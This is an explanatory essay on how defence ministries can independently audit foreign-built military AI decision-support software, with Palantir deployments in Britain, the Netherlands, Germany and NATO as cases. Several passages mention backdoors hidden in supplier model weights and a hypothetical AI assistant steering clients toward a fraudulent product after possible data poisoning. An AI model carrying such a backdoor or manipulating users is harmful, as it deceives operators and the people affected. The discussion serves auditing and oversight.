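# Independent verification of foreign-built military AI by a country's own staff

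## Vendor-operated military AI and what an audit of it covers

Many armed forces now run AI software that a foreign company builds, updates and sometimes helps to operate. Suppose a defence ministry uses such software to sort secret intelligence and suggest options to commanders, and members of parliament ask the minister how the ministry knows what the software does. The minister can pass on the supplier's assurances or report what the ministry's own staff have found. To check the software themselves, staff need skills, access and legal rights that do not come with it automatically.

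*Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.*, a motion in the Dutch parliament by Six Dijkstra, Kathmann and colleagues (2025), objected that the police and the defence ministry use software from the American company Palantir while Dutch supervisors have no access to its source code, the human-readable program from which a supplier builds the installed software. Four weeks earlier, in *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (Van Houwelingen and Tuinman, 2025), Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, had answered a question from Van Houwelingen about the same product. Tuinman confirmed that the armed forces used it but would not tell parliament which units did.

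Parliament cannot inspect a secret system itself, so it depends on people with a security clearance. A clearance is a state's decision, after background checks, that a person may see information up to a given level of secrecy. Both domestic staff (the buying state's civilian or military employees) and vendor staff (people the supplier employs or pays) can hold one. A vendor employee who is a citizen of the buying country and holds its highest clearance is still vendor staff. Independent verification means establishing what a system does from evidence that the supplier does not control.

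### What decision-support software does

*Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes AI decision-support systems as computer tools that help people make decisions in war by displaying, combining or analysing data, and in some cases by making recommendations or predictions. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them.

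According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, and the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees that developers wrote by hand. Developers now train the systems on large amounts of data instead, so auditors no longer have hand-written rules that they can follow to a result.

In a typical case, a drone sends video, a listening post sends radio intercepts, and a database holds last week's positions of enemy units. The software combines all this on one map, matching records about the same place or object. An image-recognition model flags a vehicle in the video as a probable missile launcher and attaches a score. The software then proposes to keep watching the vehicle, send a second drone, or strike with a particular aircraft. Planning tools extend this last step to whole operations. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of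 Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which data fusion, threat analysis and predictive modelling feed the successive stages of a commander's plan.

NATO has bought a product that covers most of this range. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA), lists intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and large language models among the functions of Palantir's Maven Smart System NATO. NATO completed the purchase six months after first outlining the requirement, a pace that leaves little time for a long examination beforehand.

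How much the human still does depends on how the armed force sets up the system. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports conversations in which Palantir representatives described the platform sending a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This is the company's own account of its product, but it suggests how few steps can separate "support" from a strike, and why a wrong flag early in the sequence matters.

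### The parts of the system

Several components determine what the system in the launcher example produces on a given day. The platform code joins the data, draws the map and controls who may open which file. The AI models do the recognising and predicting, and their behaviour depends on model weights, the learned numbers that reading the source code does not explain. The configuration includes settings such as the score at which the software flags a vehicle. If someone lowers that score from 0.8 to 0.6, the software will flag more launchers and raise more false alarms, even though the code and weights have not changed. The output also depends on the incoming data and the update channel, the route by which new code and new weights reach the machines. The people who maintain the system can also affect its output, and they usually have an administrator's account that gives them access to most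 of the other components.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, argue that AI differs from conventional software because its code, data, models and operations constantly interact. A model can get worse because the mission or terrain has changed, even if none of its files have. They also warn that weights from an upstream supplier can give a fielded system a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular input or condition.

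The upstream supplier may well be a company the ministry has no contract with, for instance if the platform's vendor licenses a language model from another firm. Auditing research has been slow to address this. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and presented them to 128 practitioners. The only requirement the practitioners added concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

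### Three ways to run it

A vendor-operated system is software that the supplier's employees install, maintain, update or help to run for the armed forces that use it. The term covers arrangements that divide power between the supplier and the armed forces in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can change | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer runs the software on its own machines | Domestic staff see data, settings and logs; the vendor sees what they choose to send | Domestic staff change settings and decide when to install an update; the vendor writes the update | Domestic staff can switch it off; the vendor can withhold updates or let a licence lapse |
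| The vendor's engineers work inside the buyer's network | Domestic staff, and vendor staff as far as their accounts reach | Both, though vendor staff may make most technical changes | Domestic staff can switch it off or close the vendor's accounts; the vendor can withdraw its engineers |
| The vendor hosts the software | The vendor sees the system and, in most set-ups, the data; domestic staff see outputs and whatever logs they receive | The vendor, possibly without notice | Domestic staff can stop using it; the vendor can shut it down or cut the buyer off |

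Real installations mix these arrangements. A platform on the ministry's own servers might send some queries to a language model that another company hosts, in which case the bottom row applies to that part. That part is hard to audit because the model may change after domestic staff have tested it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider's unannounced updates can make earlier results impossible to reproduce for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs.

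A ministry can also stay in the middle row and restrict the engineers. The Dutch ministry admits only screened Palantir employees of Dutch nationality and limits them to metadata, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). Such limits reduce what vendor staff can read, copy or alter, but they don't show how the software behaves, although public debate tends to treat them as if they did. The program runs the same way whoever installs it, and a ministry could bar every vendor employee from the building and still learn nothing about how the launcher detector scores a vehicle.

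### Testing, verification, validation, accreditation and audit

Suppose that the supplier of the launcher detector promises that it finds at least 90 of every 100 launchers in daytime drone video.

Testing means running the detector and recording its output. Domestic staff might run it on 500 clips in which they have already marked the launchers, and count the hits. Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and the count is evidence for or against the promised 90. Whether the verification is independent depends on where the evidence came from. If the ministry chose the clips, marked them and ran the detector on a machine it controls, the supplier had no part in producing the result. If the supplier provided the clips, it could have picked ones that suit the detector, so the ministry learns little about how the detector performs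 on other footage.

Validation checks whether a detector that meets its specification suits the job. The contract specified daytime video, so the detector may meet every figure in it and still be of little use to a brigade that fights in winter, at dusk, against an enemy who sets out wooden decoys.

Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that a system may run on a given classified network. The decision mainly concerns the safety of the network and its data, so a system built to detect launchers can be accredited and still miss half of them. The American defence department also uses a "continuous authority to operate", an approval meant to carry over from one software release to the next without a new decision each time. Lugo and Davis describe it as part of the department's procedure for rapid software delivery.

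An audit examines a system and its records against stated requirements and ends in a finding that others can check. It would cover the 500 clips, but also who ran the test, on which version, with which settings, and whether 500 clips were enough. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which supplies one type of evidence, from an audit, in which auditors judge whether all the evidence together is adequate for the conclusion and state the limits of that judgement. They also want the claim to name the system, the expected behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark, so that evidence could contradict it. An internal Dutch briefing note, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid 'AI-Decision Support Systems'*, says such software makes decisions faster and more accurate. Nobody can audit that claim until someone specifies what the decisions are more accurate than, and in which conditions.

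Even a careful finding applies only to the system the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They are writing about the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but a regularly updated targeting platform has the same problem.

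### What an audit can ask

An audit of military AI can examine whether the system works, whether it is secure, whether data leave it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether the armed forces use it lawfully. A good result on one of these questions does not rule out a terrible result on another, so it is not very useful for a member of parliament to ask simply whether anyone has audited the software.

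To find out whether the detector works, auditors mainly need to run the exact version in service, with the same settings, on material for which they already know the right answer. They can do much of this without the source code or the weights, but they cannot test the detector exhaustively because, as Lugo and Davis note, the behaviour of many AI systems varies too much across inputs and conditions. A good score in one condition, such as fog, does not show that the detector will work in another, such as snow.

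A security audit requires much deeper access. Auditors want the source code, a list of the outside components in it, the configuration, and permission to attack a copy of the system. They also want the AI models' weights so they can check for backdoors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that methods relying only on queries have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives the trigger, and an auditor who does not know the trigger would find it only by luck.

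Network records are the main evidence of whether data leave, and they should come from equipment that the buyer controls. They show what the machines sent, whereas source code shows which transmissions the developers wrote into the program. Auditors would also examine the account logs of the vendor's engineers and the files that those engineers attached to support requests. If the supplier trains a model further on the ministry's data and takes the new weights home, some of the information may leave in the weights, and a search of the traffic for documents would not detect it.

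Alteration is the most mechanical thing to check when the buyer holds the files. Auditors compute a hash of each installed file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does, and compare it with the hash of the version they examined. A match shows that the two files are identical, but not that the supplier built them from the source code that someone inspected. Auditors need separate proof of that, called binary equivalence. With a hosted model, auditors have no file to hash, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving the model's version among the open problems for investigators who have only inputs and outputs.

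Lawful use depends more on people than on code. The ICRC holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force, and it lists over-reliance on a system's outputs among the risks of decision support. Auditors therefore need to know who approved a target, what was on the screen and how long the person took. An approval log showing two seconds per target would concern a military lawyer more than anything in the source code. Auditors also need to interview operators and read their orders.

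Specialists have shorthand for these degrees of access, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. "Black-box" access fairly consistently means sending inputs and reading outputs. "White-box" access includes the weights, and Owotogbe and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for code, documentation, data and internal test results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system without the model's internals, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses it for partial access to those internals. A ministry that negotiated for "grey-box access" could get either, so it does better to name the things it wants.

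What an audit can establish also depends on who holds which evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. An outside regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause, so its conclusions are much weaker. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the general point that no single actor can see all of a complex AI system.

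A defence ministry is usually in the same position as the financial firm. Its staff can read the operational logs, which the supplier's engineers should not see, but they have probably never seen the source code or training records, which the supplier keeps. To examine these, the ministry needs an audit right, a contract term that entitles the buyer, or someone it appoints, to examine the system, its records or its supplier.

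## Why it matters who employs the auditor

A ministry with the right to audit a system must still decide who will do the audit. It can send its own employees, hire a private firm, accept an allied government's certificate, or let the supplier's engineers examine the product and report back. Suppose all four ran the launcher detector on 500 clips and reported the same count. A member of parliament would have different reasons to believe each report, because the people who produced them answer to different employers, who are subject to different laws.

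### The supplier's interest in the result

The simplest argument for domestic staff is that a supplier has a financial interest in the result. It may lose sales if its engineers report that an AI detector misses half the launchers it is meant to find, and the engineer who writes that report may lose a promotion. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed British officials and suppliers about how defence and security bodies check their AI systems. Some interviewees saw suppliers' safety claims as an attempt to mark their own homework.

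A commercial interest doesn't make the supplier's figures false, and the supplier also suffers if its product fails in front of a customer. Bias can most easily affect the choices that nobody else sees. Besides picking the clips, a supplier can run the test several times and report only the best result. So this argument mainly supports domestic control of the test and its records, and it matters much less whose engineer starts the program.

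### What the CLOUD Act compels, and of whom

Vendor staff work for a company that must obey the law of its home country. With American suppliers, European critics usually point to the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. Its core provision, in Title 18 of the US Code, requires providers of electronic communication or "remote computing" services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

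The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the act, explains who has to comply. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public, so the act covers cloud storage and email companies but not every business with a website. The company must also be under American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign firm that does enough business in the United States. The act applies regardless of who owns the data. Investigators can get a warrant for the contents of a user's account if they persuade a judge there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime. The act doesn't permit bulk collection or require providers to decrypt anything.

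The department is describing its own powers, so its reassurances deserve some caution. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne, writing for Germany's interior ministry, interpret "control" broadly. According to a summary on the Swiss legal site datenrecht, they consider any executive who can arrange for information to be sent to have control of it, and American courts could order a parent company to produce its German subsidiary's data. The scholars also doubt that a provider can avoid such orders by making itself unable to access its customers' data. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* explains that American procedure can require companies to preserve relevant information even before a case begins, and a company that has made itself unable to do so risks penalties.

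How far this reaches military software depends on who runs it. If the supplier hosts the system, it holds the data. If the ministry runs the software on isolated machines, the supplier has little to hand over beyond what its engineers have taken away in support files, and a court might not regard software installed for one ministry as a service to the public. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's British and European business, told MPs that deployments at secret level and above run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems.

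A ministry worried about espionage should consider Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as well as the CLOUD Act, which serves criminal investigations. As the Cologne scholars described it in 2025, Section 702 let American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from service providers without a judge approving each target. A court approved only the general rules, once a year. A 2024 amendment extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications.

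British ministers have said little about how these laws affect the government. The technology department told parliament in March 2026 that it had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data, according to the House of Lords Library. According to Computer Weekly, Narayan, a minister in that department, answered a question about the act a month later by writing that companies operating in Britain are subject to British law. That is true, but American companies are also subject to American law, and the two can conflict. Britain has an agreement with the United States that gives providers an extra ground for challenging an order that would break British law, but the provider has to bring the challenge, so the ministry again depends on its supplier.

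US orders for data can be secret, which is the most awkward thing about them for an auditor. According to the US Department of Justice, a provider may tell its customer about an order unless a judge forbids it, and department policy generally limits such bans to a year. If an auditor asks a vendor's engineer whether any of the ministry's data have gone to the American authorities, the engineer may therefore not answer, or may honestly say no because the company's lawyers never told them. Domestic staff can check the ministry's own network records instead of asking the vendor.

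But these laws compel companies to disclose data, not to falsify a test or hide a weakness in a launcher detector. The CLOUD Act is a good reason to limit what vendor staff can access, but a much weaker reason to think that only domestic staff can verify how the software behaves.

### Secret missions and legal responsibility

A realistic test of the detector needs footage of the launchers that the armed forces expect to meet, filmed by the sensors they will use. That footage reveals what the forces are looking for and how well they can see it. Cleared domestic staff can build the test without revealing this to the supplier. The ministry could clear the supplier's staff instead, but that would show them its blind spots, and a supplier that knows the test clips can tune its product to them. Secrecy can also hinder domestic auditors if the unit running an operation won't tell them what the software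 is for.

The state remains legally responsible for what its forces do with the software, even if the supplier's model is faulty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, makes each side responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

Article 36 of the same treaty adds a duty that applies before any fighting. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds a buyer as well as a manufacturer, and the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews says that a buyer cannot simply adopt the seller's view of whether a weapon is legal. Military lawyers examine the design, intended use and expected effects. For a system that nominates targets, they would need to know, among other things, how often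 it mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher in the conditions where the force will use it.

An ally's legal review may not establish whether the buyer can lawfully use a system, because states have accepted different rules. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy but has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It also has not joined the convention banning cluster munitions, although Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have. A planning tool that proposes cluster munitions could therefore pass an American review even though a Dutch commander may not lawfully use them.

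Article 36 doesn't settle who should run the tests. The state has to make the legal determination, but it can rely on measurements somebody else took, and it doesn't have to publish the result. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a "means or method of warfare". A shared map probably doesn't, while a model that proposes strike targets arguably does. A ministry that reads that phrase narrowly may never review the software under Article 36.

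### The case against state auditors

The supplier's engineers know the system best, including which settings cause trouble and where the software records its errors. They can show an auditor in an hour what an outsider might need weeks to find, and an audit that excludes them wastes that knowledge. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by letting a company's accountants prepare and explain the books while the auditors choose what to check. The supplier's engineers can likewise answer the auditors' questions, provided the auditors can tell when an explanation is incomplete.

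State auditors may not be able to verify a foreign-built system independently. Karner and colleagues' interviewees called the AI assurance capabilities of British defence "nascent" and "not mature". An auditor who doesn't understand the system may end up repeating the engineers' account in an official report. That could be worse than having no state auditor, because parliament would know when a report came from the supplier but would mistake this one for an independent finding.

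The ministry may also want a favourable verdict. In Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the record of a Commons debate about Palantir, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told MPs that the defence secretary alone had decided on the latest contract. An official in the same ministry who found a serious fault in the product would embarrass the defence secretary. There is also pressure to move quickly. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees said that people see assurance as standing still and value it less than running towards delivery.

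In *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) used freedom-of-information requests to show that the ministry had Palantir lead a review of how it buys software. The resulting report criticised "too many unessential veto points" and urged the ministry to streamline its scrutiny of investments. The ministry rejected only one of the report's 35 recommendations outright. An auditor who can delay a purchase is this kind of veto point, so a ministry that accepts such advice may be reluctant to employ many auditors.

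An auditor who hopes to work for the supplier in two years has a reason to be lenient with it, whatever the auditor's nationality. Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker (2026), in *The Palantir pipeline*, counted more than 30 senior British officials whom Palantir had hired. Amin and Geoghegan add that Barney Kistruck, the ministry's industrial strategy director, joined the company nine days after leaving his post. These moves do not prove that anyone changed a decision to favour the company. Pollard told MPs that people who move to contractors keep certain obligations, and praised Palantir for employing veterans.

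According to the House of Lords Library, Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology body OpenUK, argues that governments should open technology up instead of policing where it comes from. If anyone could read the code, it would matter less who employed the auditor. But military suppliers rarely allow that, and published code would still not explain the model weights.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt that state employment is enough, but much weaker reasons to leave the job to vendor staff, who have a direct interest in the result and no duty to parliament. It is better to employ domestic auditors who don't report to the officials who bought the system, restrict their later jobs with its supplier, and require the supplier's engineers to answer the auditors' questions.

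### The British dispute over Palantir's access

British ministers and some engineers who work with the defence ministry disagree publicly about what Palantir can learn from defence data. In the February 2026 debate, Pollard said that the data stay in the United Kingdom under the ministry's control, and that nobody can change the underlying data system without the ministry's consent. In a written answer reported by UK Defence Journal, he said that the ministry would own all data "used and developed" in the software, which seems to cover the results of analysis as well as the records that go in.

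A month later, *‘It beggars belief’* (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026) quoted two unnamed senior systems engineers working with the ministry, who thought such statements missed the point. One described a hypothetical parcel whose label gives a NATO part number, an address on Diego Garcia and an arrival date of 4 April. None of these facts is classified, but together they could reveal that a nuclear submarine will be there on that day. A company that sees all three could learn this secret without owning any of the data. The engineer compared the ministry's position to letting somebody read a secret love letter if they promise not to copy it. Palantir called the claims entirely false, and the ministry did not respond to the journalists.

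The two sides could both be right, because they are largely talking about different things. Ownership determines who may lawfully use the data, while the engineers are concerned with who can see them. The parcel example shows that somebody with enough access could infer a secret, but not that any Palantir employee has such access. One of the engineers went much further and said that Palantir probably has a complete profile of the whole British population. That claim deserves far less weight, because Young and Cadwalladr's report contains no document or log to support it.

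Palantir has given a contrary account. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that each NHS organisation has its own copy of the software, controls who can open its data and can audit who has seen what. He said the defence ministry's copy has the same kinds of controls, as well as stricter ones. If so, a vendor engineer could combine only the records that the ministry had opened to that engineer's account. But when the committee's chair asked whether a foreign government could seize NHS data, Mosley described the customers' control over access, and the chair said this did not quite answer the question.

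American law weakens the ownership argument further, because the CLOUD Act applies to data that a provider controls, regardless of who owns it or where it is stored. Pollard's claim that the ministry controls the underlying system is therefore the important one. Outsiders cannot check that claim, nor can they read the contract, which the ministry had still not published in November 2026, according to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026). The contract's wording matters because ownership of analysis has been disputed before. Young and Cadwalladr recount that when the New York police cancelled their contract with Palantir in 2017, the company claimed the analysis its software had produced as its own intellectual property.

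Domestic staff could settle much of the dispute with evidence the ministry should already hold. They would start by listing every account that vendor staff have used and the datasets each could open. If no account could open both the parcel records and anything that identifies submarine parts, nobody could have made the inference through those accounts. Records of searches and exports would show what vendor staff actually looked at. The network records would also need to cover error reports and usage statistics, which people rarely think of as defence data.

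The ministry could also run an experiment in which a few of its own cleared analysts, given exactly a vendor engineer's permissions, try to locate a submarine from unclassified records. If they succeeded, they would prove the unnamed engineers right about what the access makes possible. Failure would be less conclusive, because a more skilled team might succeed. No log can record what a vendor engineer remembers after going home, so it would be easier for the ministry to prove that information left than to prove that none did.

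Even a complete victory for the ministry would not show that the software's outputs are correct.

### Hiring a cleared domestic firm

A ministry without enough testers can hire a domestic company whose employees hold security clearances but work for neither the state nor the supplier. British public bodies already do this for some work. Karner and colleagues report that the company QinetiQ runs testing and evaluation at 16 defence ministry sites, and that the police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. The laboratory subcontracted a private company.

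Using a contractor is attractive because it is fast, since the firm has already hired and trained its people. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees wanted the government to set the criteria and pass marks, have contractors test against them, and then validate the system, either directly or through another tester. The state would then keep the important judgements while contractors supplied the labour.

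Britain has no scheme for certifying that assurance companies are competent, so a ministry needs some of the expertise it is trying to buy in order to choose a good one. The need for security clearances also limits the choice. Police interviewees told Karner and colleagues that they tend to return to the same few vetted companies.

In a market that small, the auditor may also be the supplier's business partner. Mosley told MPs that Palantir delivers its NHS platform in a consortium that includes Accenture and PwC. A ministry that wanted either firm to examine a Palantir product would need to ask how much that partnership is worth to the firm. The ministry should also pay the auditor itself, because a firm that depends on the supplier for its fee has much the same conflict of interest as the supplier's own staff. Some officials would still be uneasy. One interviewee thought that an assurance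 process in which everything happened "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy.

### Relying on an ally's certificate

The most developed system for relying on another country's checks is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The supplier writes a document called a security target, which lists the protections it claims the product provides, and pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product against that list. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than 30 governments accept certificates from the members that issue them, so a supplier doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in every country. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members.

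The arrangement covers only fairly light evaluations. The standard has seven assurance levels, and since a revision in 2014 members have generally had to recognise only the lowest two. Recognition extends to level four only where experts from several countries have jointly written the requirements for a type of product. At level two, the laboratory studies descriptions of the design, repeats some of the supplier's tests and looks for weaknesses that a basic attacker could exploit. The standard levels don't require the laboratory to see source code below level four, so an ordinary certificate from an ally is not evidence that anybody has read the code.

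For defence ministries, a further limit is that members of the arrangement can refuse to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information. Each certificate also covers only one version in one configuration, and only the protections the supplier listed. A supplier could get a targeting platform's login and encryption functions certified without the laboratory ever running the launcher detector. A ministry can use certificates to assess the firewall in front of the platform or the operating system beneath it, but not to judge whether the AI works.

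A buyer that wants an independent assessment might look to American military testing. The armed services run the operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. In 1983 Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to approve the test plans for major programmes, judge the results and report to the defence secretary and Congress. Its public annual reports have given foreign buyers an assessment that neither the manufacturer nor the service buying the system wrote.

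In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He described the cuts as removing duplicated work that the law didn't require. The services still run their tests, so the cuts don't show that any particular result is wrong. But about half as many people now check whether test plans are adequate and conclusions follow from the data. The cuts also illustrate the earlier worry about ministries that prefer good news, because a secretary could halve the office with a memorandum even though Congress had placed it outside the chain of command of the services whose purchases it judged.

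Foreign buyers have always been poorly placed to judge American tests, because they have no general right to the detailed results and the Americans test their own version with their own data and settings. A ministry that wants to rely on an American test should now ask for the test plan, the exact version and settings, the raw results, and the name of whoever outside the buying service reviewed them. If Washington won't release these, the minister should tell parliament that the ministry is relying on trust in an ally.

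## Limits on vendor staff in the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and NATO

On 2 June 2026 a Dutch MP, Jagtenberg, asked about a news report that Palantir could access the defence ministry's secret data. Derk Boswijk, who had succeeded Tuinman as state secretary for defence, promised parliament a written explanation before the summer. The resulting letter, sent by the Ministerie van Defensie on 29 June, describes three safeguards. Only Palantir employees who hold Dutch nationality and have passed the required screening may enter the network. All data stay under Dutch control in the ministry's private cloud, a set of servers reserved for its use. Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata.

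That was a reasonable reply to Jagtenberg's question about access to data, but it did not address the complaint Six Dijkstra and colleagues had made nine months earlier that supervisors cannot see the source code. In *Antwoord van minister Van Weel (Justitie en Veiligheid)*, Justice Minister Van Weel (2026) acknowledged that parliament had adopted their motion calling for the government to become independent of Palantir, even though the government advised against it. Boswijk did not mention source code in the letter, and the only test phase he described was for the European system he hopes will replace Palantir's.

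### Dutch nationality and screening

The nationality rule determines which Palantir employees can log in. The Dutch state can investigate and prosecute a screened Dutch citizen more easily than an engineer visiting from the United States. A foreign government may also find it harder to pressure someone who lives in the Netherlands.

But the rule applies only to people who enter the ministry's network. Palantir's developers can write its code without logging in there, and they influence the software's behavior far more than the engineer who installs it. If one of them makes a mistake in the launcher detector, a Dutch engineer with a clean record will still install the faulty software.

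The ministry also uses outside IT staff who don't work for Palantir. *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* (Monterie, 2026) reports that Boswijk told MPs the ministry now does 60 per cent of its IT management itself. It has 7,000 full-time IT workers, a quarter of whom it hires from outside. The ministry presumably screens these people too, but the safeguards in Boswijk's letter cover only Palantir's employees. To find out who could have changed a setting in the launcher detector, an auditor would have to check the accounts of all administrators, whoever they work for.

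### What metadata can reveal

Boswijk named three kinds of metadata that Palantir's staff can see: catalogue information, lineage data and usage statistics. He did not explain the terms, but they have fairly standard meanings in data platforms.

A catalogue lists the datasets in the system, typically giving each one's name, description and column names, the unit that owns it and how often it changes. Lineage data record where a dataset came from and what the software later made from it. Usage statistics show how often people open a dataset or run a search, and sometimes from which accounts.

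Suppose the launcher detector writes its results to a dataset called "vehicle detections, northern sector". The catalogue shows that the dataset exists and changes every hour. The lineage data show that it draws on a particular drone feed, and that a target list combines the detections with radio intercepts from an ally. The usage statistics show that forty people opened the target list between two and four in the morning, when three normally do.

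An engineer who saw all this could work out, without seeing any video or launcher positions, where the Dutch are looking, which ally shares intercepts with them, and that something is probably about to happen. The British example of the parcel for Diego Garcia involves the same sort of inference.

Domestic staff can limit what the metadata reveal by giving datasets neutral codes instead of descriptive names, and by releasing usage figures a week late or only as monthly totals. Each measure makes maintenance a bit harder. For example, an engineer trying to find out why the system slowed down last night needs last night's figures.

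Boswijk did not explain how the ministry enforces the metadata limit. A platform like Palantir's has its own permission system, and the ministry could use it to restrict the engineers' accounts to the catalogue. That safeguard would depend on Palantir's code working as the company describes, so the ministry would be relying on the supplier's software for protection from the supplier. The ministry could instead copy the metadata to a separate machine and give the engineers access only to that. Domestic staff could check this barrier without the company's help.

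The program has to read all the data, regardless of what Palantir's engineers can see, because a detector cannot find a launcher from a catalogue entry alone. A hidden function that altered detections or copied files would have access to the same data, even if every Palantir employee followed the rules.

Domestic auditors can also use lineage data. If they discover that one version of the detector mistakes lorries for launchers, they can find every target list that relied on it. They should compare a sample of the lineage records with logs from the drones or the ministry's own servers, because the records come from Palantir's platform and could be wrong.

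### The private cloud

According to Boswijk's letter, storage in the private cloud ensures that no data move to a data centre outside the Netherlands. This protects against a supplier that would otherwise host the data itself. The CLOUD Act could still apply, because it depends on a provider's control over data and not on where they are. Nobody can tell from the location of the servers whether the software gives correct answers.

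Van Weel had told parliament three weeks earlier that the armed forces use Palantir's software under strict measures and in fully closed environments. If he meant that the machines have no outside connection, data could leave only if someone physically carried it out. But software updates have to get in, and cooperation with NATO requires some information to go out. So there must be controlled transfer points, which neither minister described, and domestic staff could record what passes through them in each direction.

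The ministry's wider cloud plans are also delayed. Monterie reports that the ministry has put three billion euros into an IT modernisation programme called GrIT and has finished two of its 42 blocks. Its Private Cloud Platform is well behind schedule, and Boswijk expects the whole programme to finish at the end of 2030. Boswijk did not say which cloud holds the Palantir data, so the delay may not affect it.

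The Ministerie van Defensie briefing note that advised Boswijk to send the letter lists "legal sovereignty" as a principle of the policy but gives "none" under legal considerations. That entry may mean little, since the officials were probably asking whether any legal obstacle prevented Boswijk from sending a letter, and they may have dealt with the CLOUD Act elsewhere.

### What the Dutch parliament knows

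Boswijk had given parliament a longer list of safeguards earlier in June. Boswijk (2026), in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026*, wrote that the ministry reduces the risks with operational, contractual, technical and organisational measures, and uses the software only in specific, delimited places. Boswijk did not describe the contractual measures, so MPs cannot tell whether they include a right for the ministry's own staff to inspect the software.

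They also lack a complete list of what there is to inspect. The Marechaussee, the military police force that guards the Dutch borders, had used Palantir's software in a passenger-information system, but the justice minister left this out when answering MPs' questions about Palantir in August 2025. Van Weel later explained, in answer to questions about the Marechaussee, that border control was the migration minister's responsibility at the time. He added that no overview exists of all the government's current, planned and expired Palantir contracts, because each service does its own purchasing. His explanation for the omission is plausible, but an auditor has to start from a list of installations, and the division of responsibilities between ministers was enough to leave this one out.

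Ministers have described the NATO connection in different ways too. In his September 2025 exchange with Van Houwelingen, Tuinman said that the armed forces used Palantir's software only for military operations and for working with NATO partners. On 5 June 2026, Van Weel told parliament that the ministry was investigating how far the technology could help with NATO cooperation. Four days later, Boswijk listed this cooperation among the software's current uses. All three statements could be true if they refer to different Palantir products, but an outsider has no way to find out whether they do.

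### Germany and Switzerland

In April 2026, the German armed forces refused to let industry staff into their national database. This is stricter than the Dutch rule, which depends on an engineer's nationality, because it excludes the supplier's employees even if they are German citizens with a high clearance. It also fits better with the worry about divided loyalties, since the supplier pays its engineers whatever their nationality.

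A ministry that follows the German example needs domestic staff to install the software, load updates and diagnose crashes. They will learn a good deal about the system, and some of it would help them audit it later. But they could still run the launcher detector for years without discovering that it fails in fog, because keeping a program running does not require measuring its errors.

The auditors will still want to question the supplier's engineers, and the ministry can arrange this without giving the engineers access to the database. It could set up a separate copy of the software with invented data, where the engineers demonstrate how a function works. Domestic staff could then repeat the demonstration on the real system.

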